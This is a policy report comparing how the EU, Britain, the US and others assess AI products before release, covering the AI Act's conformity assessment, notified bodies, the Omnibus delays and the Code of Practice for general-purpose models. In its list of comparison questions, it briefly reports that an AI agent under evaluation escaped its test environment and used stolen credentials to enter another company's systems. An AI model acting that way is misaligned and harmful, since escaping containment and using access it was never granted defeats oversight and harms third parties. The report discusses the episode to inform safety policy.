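# Assessing AI safety before products reach the market: how different jurisdictions organise it and where each model falls short

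## What assessing an AI product before release involves

A pre-market assessment examines a product's safety before anyone may sell it or offer it to the public. New drugs, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors go through one, but companies release most software without one and fix the problems users complain about. In the past few years, several governments have started to treat some AI products more like drugs or aircraft. The European Union requires the makers of certain AI products to show that those products meet legal requirements. Britain and the United States run public institutes that test the most capable models, often before release. China has a registration system, and some US states have begun to license private assessors.

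### Why check before sale at all

The alternative to assessing products before release is to let firms release what they like and make them pay for the damage. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors for choosing between the two approaches: whether the authority or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether victims would sue, and what each approach costs to run. Ability to pay matters because a firm with $50 million in assets loses no more in a $5 billion accident than in a $50 million one, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger accident.

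Suing is also hard. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that existing US law can deal with most harm from AI, but concedes that a victim has to show what the developer should have done differently inside a model with billions of parameters, and that such cases take years. By OpenAI's estimate, 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania. At 900 million users, Hilbert calculates, that comes to 630,000 people a week, while the lawsuits that link chatbots to psychosis are still under way. (The figure counts people who show the signs, not people whom the chatbot made ill.)

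Compensation cannot undo some kinds of harm. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the US government set up its aviation regulator in response to the 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. There was still time to prevent the next crash, but Mark and Scher doubt that there would be a second chance with an AI system that is more intelligent than people and pursues the wrong aims. The strength of this argument depends on the product. A company can change or withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but once it has published a model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), it cannot recall them, because anyone may have kept a copy.

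Buyers may not drive bad AI products out of the market by themselves. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 330 people, who each made 30 decisions, such as whether a skin image showed cancer or whether a hotel review was fake. They could hand any decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad. Participants who saw no quality information were told after every decision whether it had been correct, but their estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved. They overestimated the number when few systems were bad and underestimated it when many were.

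An accuracy label raised participants' earnings even though a third of the bad systems carried a good label, but the gain faded once nine in ten systems were bad. The experiment probably slightly understates buyers' ability, because the pool changed after every round and nobody could get to know a particular product. But the labels were honest by design, which can't be assumed of benchmark scores that sellers choose for their own advertising, so someone other than the seller has to vouch for the label. Buyers' skill also does not protect people who never chose the product, such as applicants rejected by an employer's software.

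The developer has the training records, the internal test results and the unreleased model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a company's statements about its own product draw on this inside knowledge, but the company has an interest in what they conclude. Outsiders may have no such interest, but they often lack the access needed to judge the product. The paper considers the company's conflict of interest structural, because the firm that judges whether a model is safe enough is also racing to release it.

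This last argument can also support the opposite conclusion, though. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) argues that regulation falls short because the regulator is ignorant about risk. Liability falls short too, because some firms escape suit or cannot pay, and the paper concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either. Hilbert similarly proposes using both for AI, with permission required before sale for some systems with significant or severe consequences, and the courts handling the great majority, from spell-checkers to entertainment recommenders. A government that checks products before sale needs a way to get the evidence from the firm.

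### From self-declaration to approval

The weakest arrangement is self-declaration, in which the developer examines its own product and states that it is safe or meets some standard.

Under voluntary outside testing, a developer lets outsiders test its product before release. The large AI companies have done this with the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and usually have no regulatory powers. Brundage and colleagues credit such pre-deployment testing with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. But the developer decides whether to invite anyone, and has considerable influence over when the test happens, what it covers and what the public learns about it.

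Under mandatory outside assessment, the law requires the developer to have another body examine the product before sale. The EU does this for some products through notified bodies, which are usually private organisations designated for the task by a member state. The strongest arrangement is regulatory approval, where the product cannot go on the market without a regulator's permission.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes much the same progression as one a country could follow over time. Companies first share the results of their own tests, then independent bodies also run tests, and eventually a regulator decides on release. Besides approving or refusing release, the regulator could ask for more tests, more safeguards or further training of the model.

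This strongest arrangement is usually called approval regulation. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), a political scientist's essay that takes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as its main case, defines it as an arrangement in which the regulator requires a firm to run experiments on a new product before marketing it, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may market it. Later that year, *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) widened the definition from marketing to any later step, so that it could also cover a regulator whose permission a company needs before training a large model.

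Assessing a product before release requires both experiments and the power to veto the release. A licence that a firm gets by paying a fee and filling in a form involves a veto but no experiments. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but their right to release the models did not depend on those results.

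The firm's testing and the regulator's decision strengthen each other. The regulator probably sets a higher standard than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more, and in the way the regulator wants. A firm planning more products also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, which will rule on those too. According to Carpenter and Ezell, most of the cost comes from the experiments, not the final decision.

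Carpenter and Ezell do not recommend copying drug regulation for AI. Approval works for drugs because regulators can identify the product, know most of what tends to go wrong with it, and would notice if a firm developed one in secret. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that these conditions hold yet for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

An assessment's legal force also doesn't determine how thorough it is. A voluntary test with deep access to a model may well find more than a compulsory review of the developer's paperwork. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate four-level scale for thoroughness, based on how much the auditor has to take on trust. The first level corresponds to the best current practice. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. In January 2026, they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

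### The model and the system

An assessment of an AI product can examine at least two things, the model or the system that contains it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents and found the boundary between the two terms unclear in many of them. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture (the structure in which the parameters are arranged), while a system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. EU law makes a similar distinction. Under recital 97 of the AI Act (reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*), a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it counts as a system.

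Suppose a company takes one language model and builds two products on it. One drafts emails for office staff. The other reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The parameters are identical. Yet only the ranking tool falls under Annex III of the Act, also in *AI Act Documents*, which lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. That makes it a high-risk system, one that has to meet the Act's strictest product requirements because of its use. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the reason: such tools may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. General drafting tools mostly stay outside the category even in a personnel department, in the view of the law firm Ropes & Gray, though it warns that the line is not always clear. (The requirements for high-risk uses of this kind start to apply only on 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's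 *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.)

An assessor of the ranking tool would want to run it on realistic applications, compare how it treats older and younger candidates with similar qualifications, and check how closely recruiters follow the ranking. Hilbert mentions a hiring system that in 2020 automatically rejected women over 54 and men over 59. Assessors can find a fault like that by running the whole system on applicants of different ages.

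An assessor of the model has no particular use to test against, so they test what anyone could do with it, such as whether it can help a criminal break into a computer network or how easily a user can get past its safeguards by prompting. An employer cannot tell from good results on these tests whether the ranking tool is fair, because the unfairness may come from the toolmaker's instructions or from the way scores are turned into a shortlist. Similarly, a government cannot tell from a fair ranking whether the model could assist a cyberattack.

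A Chinese court has already applied the distinction between model and system in a criminal case, convicting the developers of the chat application AlienChat of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court held them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because system-level components had led the model to produce the material.

Assessment gets harder when a second company alters the model itself. Further training and the surrounding software can both change what a model does, so it is unclear when the result counts as a new product that needs a new assessment. Carpenter and Ezell add that the second company may be unable to test properly because the original developer does not share much of the necessary information. AI agents carry out tasks with some autonomy. The European Commission regards them as systems that contain a general-purpose model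 (one that can do many different tasks), so the rules for models and the rules for systems typically both apply. Brundage and colleagues would start with the model, because improving it benefits every product that uses it, but they also expect high-risk settings to need their own assessments.

### Three roles and three kinds of independence

Assessing an AI product before release involves setting a standard, testing the product against it, and deciding whether the product may be released. A single body could do all three, but even the FDA shares the work. It specifies the trials a new drug needs and decides whether to approve it, while the manufacturer runs the trials and submits the results.

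For AI, the main dispute is over whether the body that tests products should also make the regulatory decisions. Hilbert sees a gap in the powers of the British and American institutes, which develop benchmarks and run evaluations but cannot attach conditions to a release or order a recall. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British policy, leans towards leaving the British institute as it is, because it advances the science of testing by working with companies, and they might cooperate less with a body that could penalise them. A separate regulator would make the decisions and draw on the institute's expertise. That worry is reasonable, but Carpenter and Ezell observe that a regulator's ability to dictate how firms test depends heavily on its control over market entry. An institute without that control has to rely on goodwill, or on a regulator willing to act on its findings.

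If the developer chooses the standard for an assessment, an outside tester can only confirm that the developer has met its own standard. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to define the criteria themselves.

An assessor can be independent of one party but not of another. For example, a private auditor may be free from ministers' instructions but still hesitate to fail the client who hired it. An assessor is independent of the developer if the developer has no hold over the result. The most obvious hold is money, but a publicly funded institute also depends on the developer if it needs the developer's consent to see the model. An assessor is independent of the government of the day if ministers cannot dictate its findings or redirect its powers to other purposes. Independence from whoever pays for the assessment is a separate matter, because the payer may be the developer,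 an insurer, a customer or the treasury.

The remedies also differ. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early-warning system for AI risks, treats regulatory capture (a regulator coming to serve the firms it oversees) and abuse by the state as separate dangers. Against capture, it lists waiting periods for people who move between industry and regulator, and panels that include several interest groups. Against abuse, it lists limits on how the state may use the information, and clauses that make the powers expire. For the problem of payment, Brundage and colleagues suggest public disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Reducing one kind of dependence can increase another, as when paying assessors from the public budget frees them from their clients' fees but gives ministers more influence over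 them.

### Questions for comparing the regimes

Five questions make the regimes comparable.

- Who assesses? The answer includes who chose the assessor and who pays.
- Against what standard? It may be a statute, a technical norm, the developer's own safety policy or the assessor's judgement, and it may concern the model or the system.
- When? "Before release" can be too late. In July 2026 an AI agent under evaluation at OpenAI, with its safety filters deliberately switched off, escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to get into another company's systems. Hilbert puts the episode at four and a half days and about 17,600 recorded actions. No sale had to take place for the harm to occur. An assessment can also go out of date within weeks if the developer keeps changing the product.
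- With what access? An assessor may see only what any customer sees, or may also examine the model's internals, the training records and the staff who made the decisions.
- With what power to stop? This means legal authority to delay, refuse or reverse a release. A developer may hold a model back because a tester found something alarming, but in that case the decision was still the developer's.

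## The European Union: conformity assessment of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates risky AI systems as products. It uses a method the EU has applied since the 1980s to goods such as toys, lifts and pressure vessels. EU law sets broad safety requirements and leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies. The manufacturer goes through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the requirements, then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. It may then sell the product in every member state. For many goods the manufacturer does all of this alone, but for riskier ones a notified body has to take part. National market surveillance authorities normally have no role until goods are on sale, when they can inspect them and order them off the market.

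Conformity assessment depends heavily on harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from the standards bodies and lists in the EU's Official Journal. These technical standards are voluntary, but the law presumes that a product that follows them meets the requirements they cover. AI developers need them because the Act's wording is general. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no maximum error rate for a tool that screens CVs. If the standards bodies fail to produce the standards, the Commission can write "common specifications" instead.

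Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, amended parts of this system and postponed the rules on high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The article numbers below follow the marked-up text of the full Act in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

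### The high-risk list

A system is high-risk either because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

The product test covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if that type of product must be assessed by an outside body. Section A of Annex I lists the relevant laws, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. The Omnibus narrowed what counts as a safety component. Software meant to stop lift doors closing on a passenger counts, but software that improves service by sending lift cars to the busiest floors counts only if its failure would endanger someone. The Omnibus also removed machinery from Section A. Machines will instead follow their own regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by 2 August 2028.

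The test based on use covers the eight areas in Annex III:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education
4. employment
5. essential services, such as credit and welfare benefits
6. law enforcement
7. migration and border control
8. the courts and elections

Each area covers only specific uses. The education area includes software that marks exams or decides admissions, but not a school's timetabling program.

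Article 6(3) lets the provider (the Act's term for whoever develops a system and markets it under their own name) conclude that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk. The system must pose no significant risk and do something limited, such as a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for a human decision. A program that only converts CVs into a common layout might qualify, but one that profiles the applicants is always high-risk.

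The provider makes this judgement itself, records its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but consumer groups, doctors and the EU's data protection authorities objected, according to Niestadt (2026) in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament. The final law kept the requirement but shortened the form. This was probably right, because an authority can hardly question an exemption it doesn't know about.

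### From technical requirements to reassessment

A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants by their CVs cannot claim the exemption in Article 6(3), because ranking people involves profiling them.

The company must first build the tool to meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. It must manage risks throughout the tool's life and use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. The tool must keep logs and be accurate, robust and secure against attack. Recruiters must get instructions that state the tool's limits, and they must be able to understand and override its output. None of these articles sets a maximum gap between the rates at which the tool shortlists men and women. The company decides what gap is acceptable and must be able to defend that decision. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling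 and the reporting of serious incidents.

The company then prepares the technical documentation, which describes the system, its design choices, training data and test results, and the plan for monitoring it after sale. The company must keep this file for ten years. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Omnibus requires notified bodies to accept.

The assessment follows a procedure called internal control, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its *Annex VI* page. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements. It also checks that the design process and the monitoring plan match the documentation. The company does all three checks itself and doesn't have to send the results to anyone.

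The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for the claim that the tool conforms, and adds the CE mark, which can be digital. Before sale it also registers itself and the tool in the EU database. Most of the database is public, but entries for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section. The authorities can learn from the entry that the tool exists, but the company does not have to wait for anyone to approve it.

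Only the company selling this tool can refuse its release in advance. After release, a market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and training data, order corrections or take the tool off the market. A provider that breaks its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the company replaced the language model in its ranking tool, it would probably need a new assessment. It would not need one for a tool that keeps learning from recruiters' choices, as long as it had set out the expected changes in the original documentation. This exception is sensible for small adjustments, but it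 gives a self-assessing company some room to describe its future changes broadly.

An employer can also become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk tool or by turning a general chatbot into one that ranks applicants. Carpenter and Ezell worried that companies that become providers this way would lack the information to test properly. The Omnibus addresses this problem by requiring the original provider to share technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. But a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system is exempt, and many chatbot companies could add such an exclusion to their terms of use.

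### The routes in Article 43

Article 43 of the Act determines who carries out the assessment. The table gives the routes in the version now in force.

| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, areas 2 to 8 (CV screening, credit scoring, exam marking and so on) | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system that follows harmonised standards or common specifications in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
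| Biometric system for which these are missing, or which follows them only in part | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, where outside assessment applies | A market surveillance authority, acting as notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a product covered by Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product law specifies | 2 August 2028 |

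Seven of the eight Annex III areas therefore involve no outside assessor. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of systems in areas 2 to 8 "shall follow" internal control, which "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body." Software that helps a judge research the law or an official decide an asylum claim takes this route, as does the CV tool.

According to recital 125 of the Act, the legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because existing certifiers knew product safety and these systems posed a different kind of risk. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can later move areas 2 to 8 to notified bodies without a full new law. It would have to consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Learning how well internal control works could take years, because the evidence will have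 to come from systems that authorities inspect after sale.

#### A face-recognition system

Suppose a company sells a system that compares faces in a stadium's camera feed with photographs of banned fans. This is remote biometric identification, which belongs to area 1. (Software that only confirms a person's claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks, is not on the list.) The company may carry out the assessment itself if harmonised standards exist and it has applied them in full. It must go to a notified body if no such standards exist and the Commission has issued no common specifications.

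Under the procedure in Annex VII, the notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, with full access to the training and testing data sets where necessary. It can demand more tests, and run its own if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model and its parameters. It can refuse a certificate, and if the training data were the problem, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, during which the notified body carries out periodic audits. On the five questions for comparing regimes, this route is strong on access and on the power to stop.

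If the company sells to the police instead, the market surveillance authority, generally a data protection authority, takes the notified body's place. (The Act bans most real-time use of such systems by police in public places, so this applies only to the uses that remain lawful.) A public assessor has no commercial interest in passing the product, but it will later have to supervise a system it approved. It is also involved only when the company uses the Annex VII procedure. Once suitable standards exist, a company that follows them in full can choose internal control instead, even for a face-recognition system meant for the police.

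The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a separate procedure for high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. When such a system needs outside assessment, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit for the Act, is formally responsible, but the Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly.

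#### A diagnostic device

A program that marks suspected tumours on mammograms is a medical device under a 2017 EU regulation. Software that informs diagnosis generally falls into a risk class that requires assessment by a notified body. That requirement makes the program high-risk under the AI Act.

The manufacturer follows a single procedure, the one for medical devices, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it. The old text of Article 43(3) already gave the notified body the access to data and models set out in Annex VII. The Omnibus added an assessment of the quality management system that the AI Act requires, along with later audits. The procedure for medical devices still takes precedence if a medical product also appears on the Annex III list.

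Some product laws let manufacturers avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. Manufacturers that add AI to such a product keep this option only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. If the AI standards are late, manufacturers who would otherwise have assessed themselves may therefore have to use a notified body.

### Requirements for notified bodies

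Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider it assesses, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not design, sell or use such systems, or work as consultants on them. The body must keep what it learns confidential and carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. It must always have enough staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data and the legal requirements, and it must be competent to judge any work it gives to subcontractors.

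Each member state names a notifying authority, which examines applicants, designates those that qualify and monitors them afterwards. The authority can restrict or withdraw a designation. The Commission and the other member states can object to a new designation within a short period, and the Commission can investigate a body whose competence is in doubt.

A notified body's designation covers only certain kinds of AI. The Omnibus introduced codes that specify both the product or use and the technology. A body might hold the code for medical devices and the code for systems that process images. Generative AI has its own code, while agents come under "emerging" technologies. The codes should keep a firm that understands X-ray software from certifying a chatbot, but they also divide an already small supply of assessors into smaller groups.

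The provider chooses and pays its notified body. Independence rules bar the body from involvement in the provider's business, but it still has to compete for the provider as a client. Experiments with auditors suggest that this can affect what they report.

It is hard to say exactly how many bodies are designated under the Act, although the Commission must publish a list and keep it up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 35* page. One sign of the pace is that DEKRA (2026), a large testing company, announced in March 2026, less than five months before the original deadline, that it was the first certification body accredited for biometric AI systems under the Act. The accreditation came from the Dutch Accreditation Council and covers remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people by biometric traits. Accreditation confirms technical competence, but a member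 state must still notify the body before it can issue certificates under the Act. At that point, DEKRA had announced only its accreditation.

### Why the dates moved

The Omnibus delayed the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until the rules apply, no provider has to carry out an assessment under the Act.

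The official explanation, given in the Omnibus's recitals, is that standards, common specifications, guidance, national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were all late, so compliance would have cost firms more than expected. Niestadt adds that the Commission's consultations had identified delays in designating assessment bodies.

The figures on authorities support this account. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. By 17 June 2026, according to a tally by the Future of Life Institute, nine had designated both, 12 were partly there and six had designated neither. Germany's upper house cleared the national law only in July 2026. The TÜV-Verband, in *KI-MIG*, welcomed it and called for fast procedures for designating assessors. (This is the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, some of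 which are notified bodies.)

In a position paper, *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), notified bodies for medical devices predicted that there would probably be a shortage of designated bodies if authorities were late. They doubted that a full new designation under the AI Act would produce enough assessors in time, and wanted existing bodies to assess medical AI under the designations they already had. In October 2025 their association, Team-NB, warned that the shortage could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI, according to Taylor (2025) in *Euro Roundup*.

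The Omnibus gives the notified bodies much of what they wanted. A body already designated under a product law in Section A may assess AI in those products if the authorities have checked its independence and competence. It has until late January 2028, 18 months after the Omnibus took effect, to apply for designation under the AI Act, and a single application can cover several product laws. Recital 18 describes this interim power to assess AI as lasting for those 18 months, but the rules for medical devices start only in August 2028. The article sets a deadline for applying and doesn't say that the power then ends. If authorities follow the recital, the power will lapse about six months before any manufacturer is obliged to obtain an assessment, and only bodies that have completed the new designation will be able to carry one out.

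The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have tied the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support, with a start no later than the present dates. According to Niestadt, telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place before the rules started, while the technology association CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates. The legislators chose fixed dates, which lets firms plan but means the rules will start on time even if the standards are late again.

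In the Commission's consultation, non-governmental organisations and members of the public argued against changing the timetable. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, listed the postponement among several changes that in its view went far beyond "targeted modification." Critics also questioned the evidence. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. It estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million in administrative costs, but this estimate does not account for harm to applicants rejected by faulty tools during the delay.

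The case for delay is stronger for some systems than for others. Without standards, a provider of face recognition would have needed a notified body when hardly any were available, and might have been unable to sell its system at all. The maker of the CV tool didn't need a notified body. It would have had to work out what the requirements meant, with more legal uncertainty and cost, but it could have completed internal control and sold the tool. The shortage of notified bodies therefore justifies the delay only for systems that need one. For most systems listed in Annex III, the case for delay depends on the lack of standards and guidance.

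The delay will also have effects after the rules start, because Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market at that point until their design changes significantly. Later copies of the same type and model are exempt too, since the exemption depends on when the first unit went on sale. A company that launches its CV tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without an assessment as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030. Software changes often, so many exemptions may be short, but the rule gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and to put off improvements that might count as significant.

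### The record in medical devices

Medical devices are the best available test of the notified-body model, because notified bodies have assessed them since the 1990s. The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system, but PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel its documentation described. French inspectors discovered this in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. A French court later sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison for fraud.

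TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing every visit. It never tested the implants or examined PIP's business records, which could have shown what silicone the company was buying. A German patient sued, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but did have to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. In 2021 a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

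PIP deceived its assessor, which was checking documents and procedures, by making a product that did not match the documents. No assessment will catch every fraud, but the 2017 regulation on medical devices tightened the rules. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years, and each body had to apply for a new designation under stricter conditions. The maker of the mammogram program will face these visits. Under the AI Act, internal control involves no outside assessor. Its procedure for assessment by a notified body requires periodic audits and allows further tests during them, but it does not require any audit to be unannounced. The face-recognition company might therefore show its assessor one version of the software and run another.

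The stricter rules then caused a bottleneck. Notified bodies had to qualify again just as manufacturers needed new certificates for devices that had been on sale for years. When the German firm TÜV Nord Cert was designated under the 2017 device regulation, there were still only 26 notified bodies, according to Medtech Insight's *New German Notified Body Designated Under EU's MDR*. By October 2022, according to the Commission, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. A certificate commonly took 13 to 18 months. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older products from 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk, because it feared that hospitals would run short of devices.

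Certification capacity did recover. The number of certificates under the 2017 rules on medical devices and on diagnostic tests such as blood tests doubled from 2,780 in 2022 to 5,627 in 2023, according to *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026). By 2025 growth had slowed, and notified bodies were cutting staff because they had less work. The health institute GÖG (2026) counted 53 designated bodies under the two sets of rules. Some of the spare capacity may be temporary, since the extended deadlines let manufacturers delay their applications.

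Manufacturers still complain about unpredictable costs and waiting times. New EU rules will regulate notified bodies' quotations and timelines for contracts signed from 25 February 2027. Notified bodies doubt they have the resources to comply, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). If they are right, they will still be adjusting to these time limits as the extended deadlines for older devices run out and the AI requirements start in August 2028.

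Medical AI might leave this part of the Act before then. The EU is revising its device rules again, and in September 2026 the TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned that the reform could remove medical devices from the AI Act. Commenting on the position of the European Parliament's health committee, the TÜV-Verband argued that exemptions from the Act and fewer independent assessments could create new risks for patients. It has an obvious interest in the outcome because its members earn money from such assessments. The effect of an exit would depend on what replaced the AI requirements. Machinery left the same list on the condition that equivalent requirements were added to its own regulation.

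## The European Union: the AI Office and general-purpose models

Conformity assessment depends on what a system is for, and a general-purpose model is not built for one particular use. The AI Act therefore has separate rules for these models, which the European Commission enforces through its AI Office. A company that sells a CV-screening tool usually answers to a national authority, while the developer of the language model inside it answers to the AI Office.

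Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. These developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

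The developer must do much of this work before release, but it doesn't need the AI Office's permission to release the model.

### The computing threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), according to the text of Article 51 on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. By that rule, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the threshold.

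Developers can do this calculation before training starts because they have to reserve the chips in advance. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* gives this planning as a reason for early notification. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The AI Office can therefore learn about a model months before its release, but the notification only has to show that the model meets the threshold and needn't include any safety evidence.

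The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it. It will probably need this power, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

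A company that further trains someone else's model can also take on a developer's duties. The rough test in the Commission's guidelines is whether the extra training used more than a third as much computing as the original training. A company can remove a model's safeguards with far less computing than that.

### What signatories of the Code of Practice do before release

The Act doesn't specify how to assess systemic risk or how much of it is acceptable. Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice to fill the gap, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

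A signatory first writes a safety and security framework. The framework sets out how it will test its models, which levels of risk it will accept and which safeguards it will add as models become more capable. For cyberattacks, one level might begin when a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The signatory sends the framework to the AI Office but does not need its approval.

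Before release, the signatory carries out a full risk assessment. It must always examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The signatory must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the result with the levels in its framework. If a risk is unacceptable under that framework, the signatory has committed not to release the model until it has reduced the risk.

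Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The signatory can skip this step if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is realistic, since few organisations can test a frontier model, but it means that a shortage of evaluators can leave a model without outside testing.

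The signatory sends the AI Office a model report that covers all this, explains why the signatory considers the risks acceptable, and includes the outside evaluators' findings. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later.

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as requiring both experiments and a veto. The Code provides for the experiments, but the developer still decides whether to release the model, using criteria it wrote itself. Even if an official reads the model report on the day of release, millions of people may already be using the model.

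Signing the Code also gives a developer less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the European Parliament and Council state in the Omnibus that codes of practice create no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity throughout the EU.

### Objections to the Code

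Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Code does go beyond the Act in its detail. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models, but not to hire outsiders to do it. Meta must still meet the Act's duties and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so. Non-signatories can also expect more requests for information, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

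Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. It called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation and objected to the copyright rules in particular. The safety commitments were evidently not its main objection, since it could have rejected them too. Google signed the whole Code but warned that the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe.

Others found the Code too weak. The Future Society, a non-profit that took part in the drafting, objected that the AI Office would get essential information only once a model was on the market. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained in March 2025 that a draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy optional. Under the final Code, signatories are to consider such risks, but the compulsory list still has only the four categories above.

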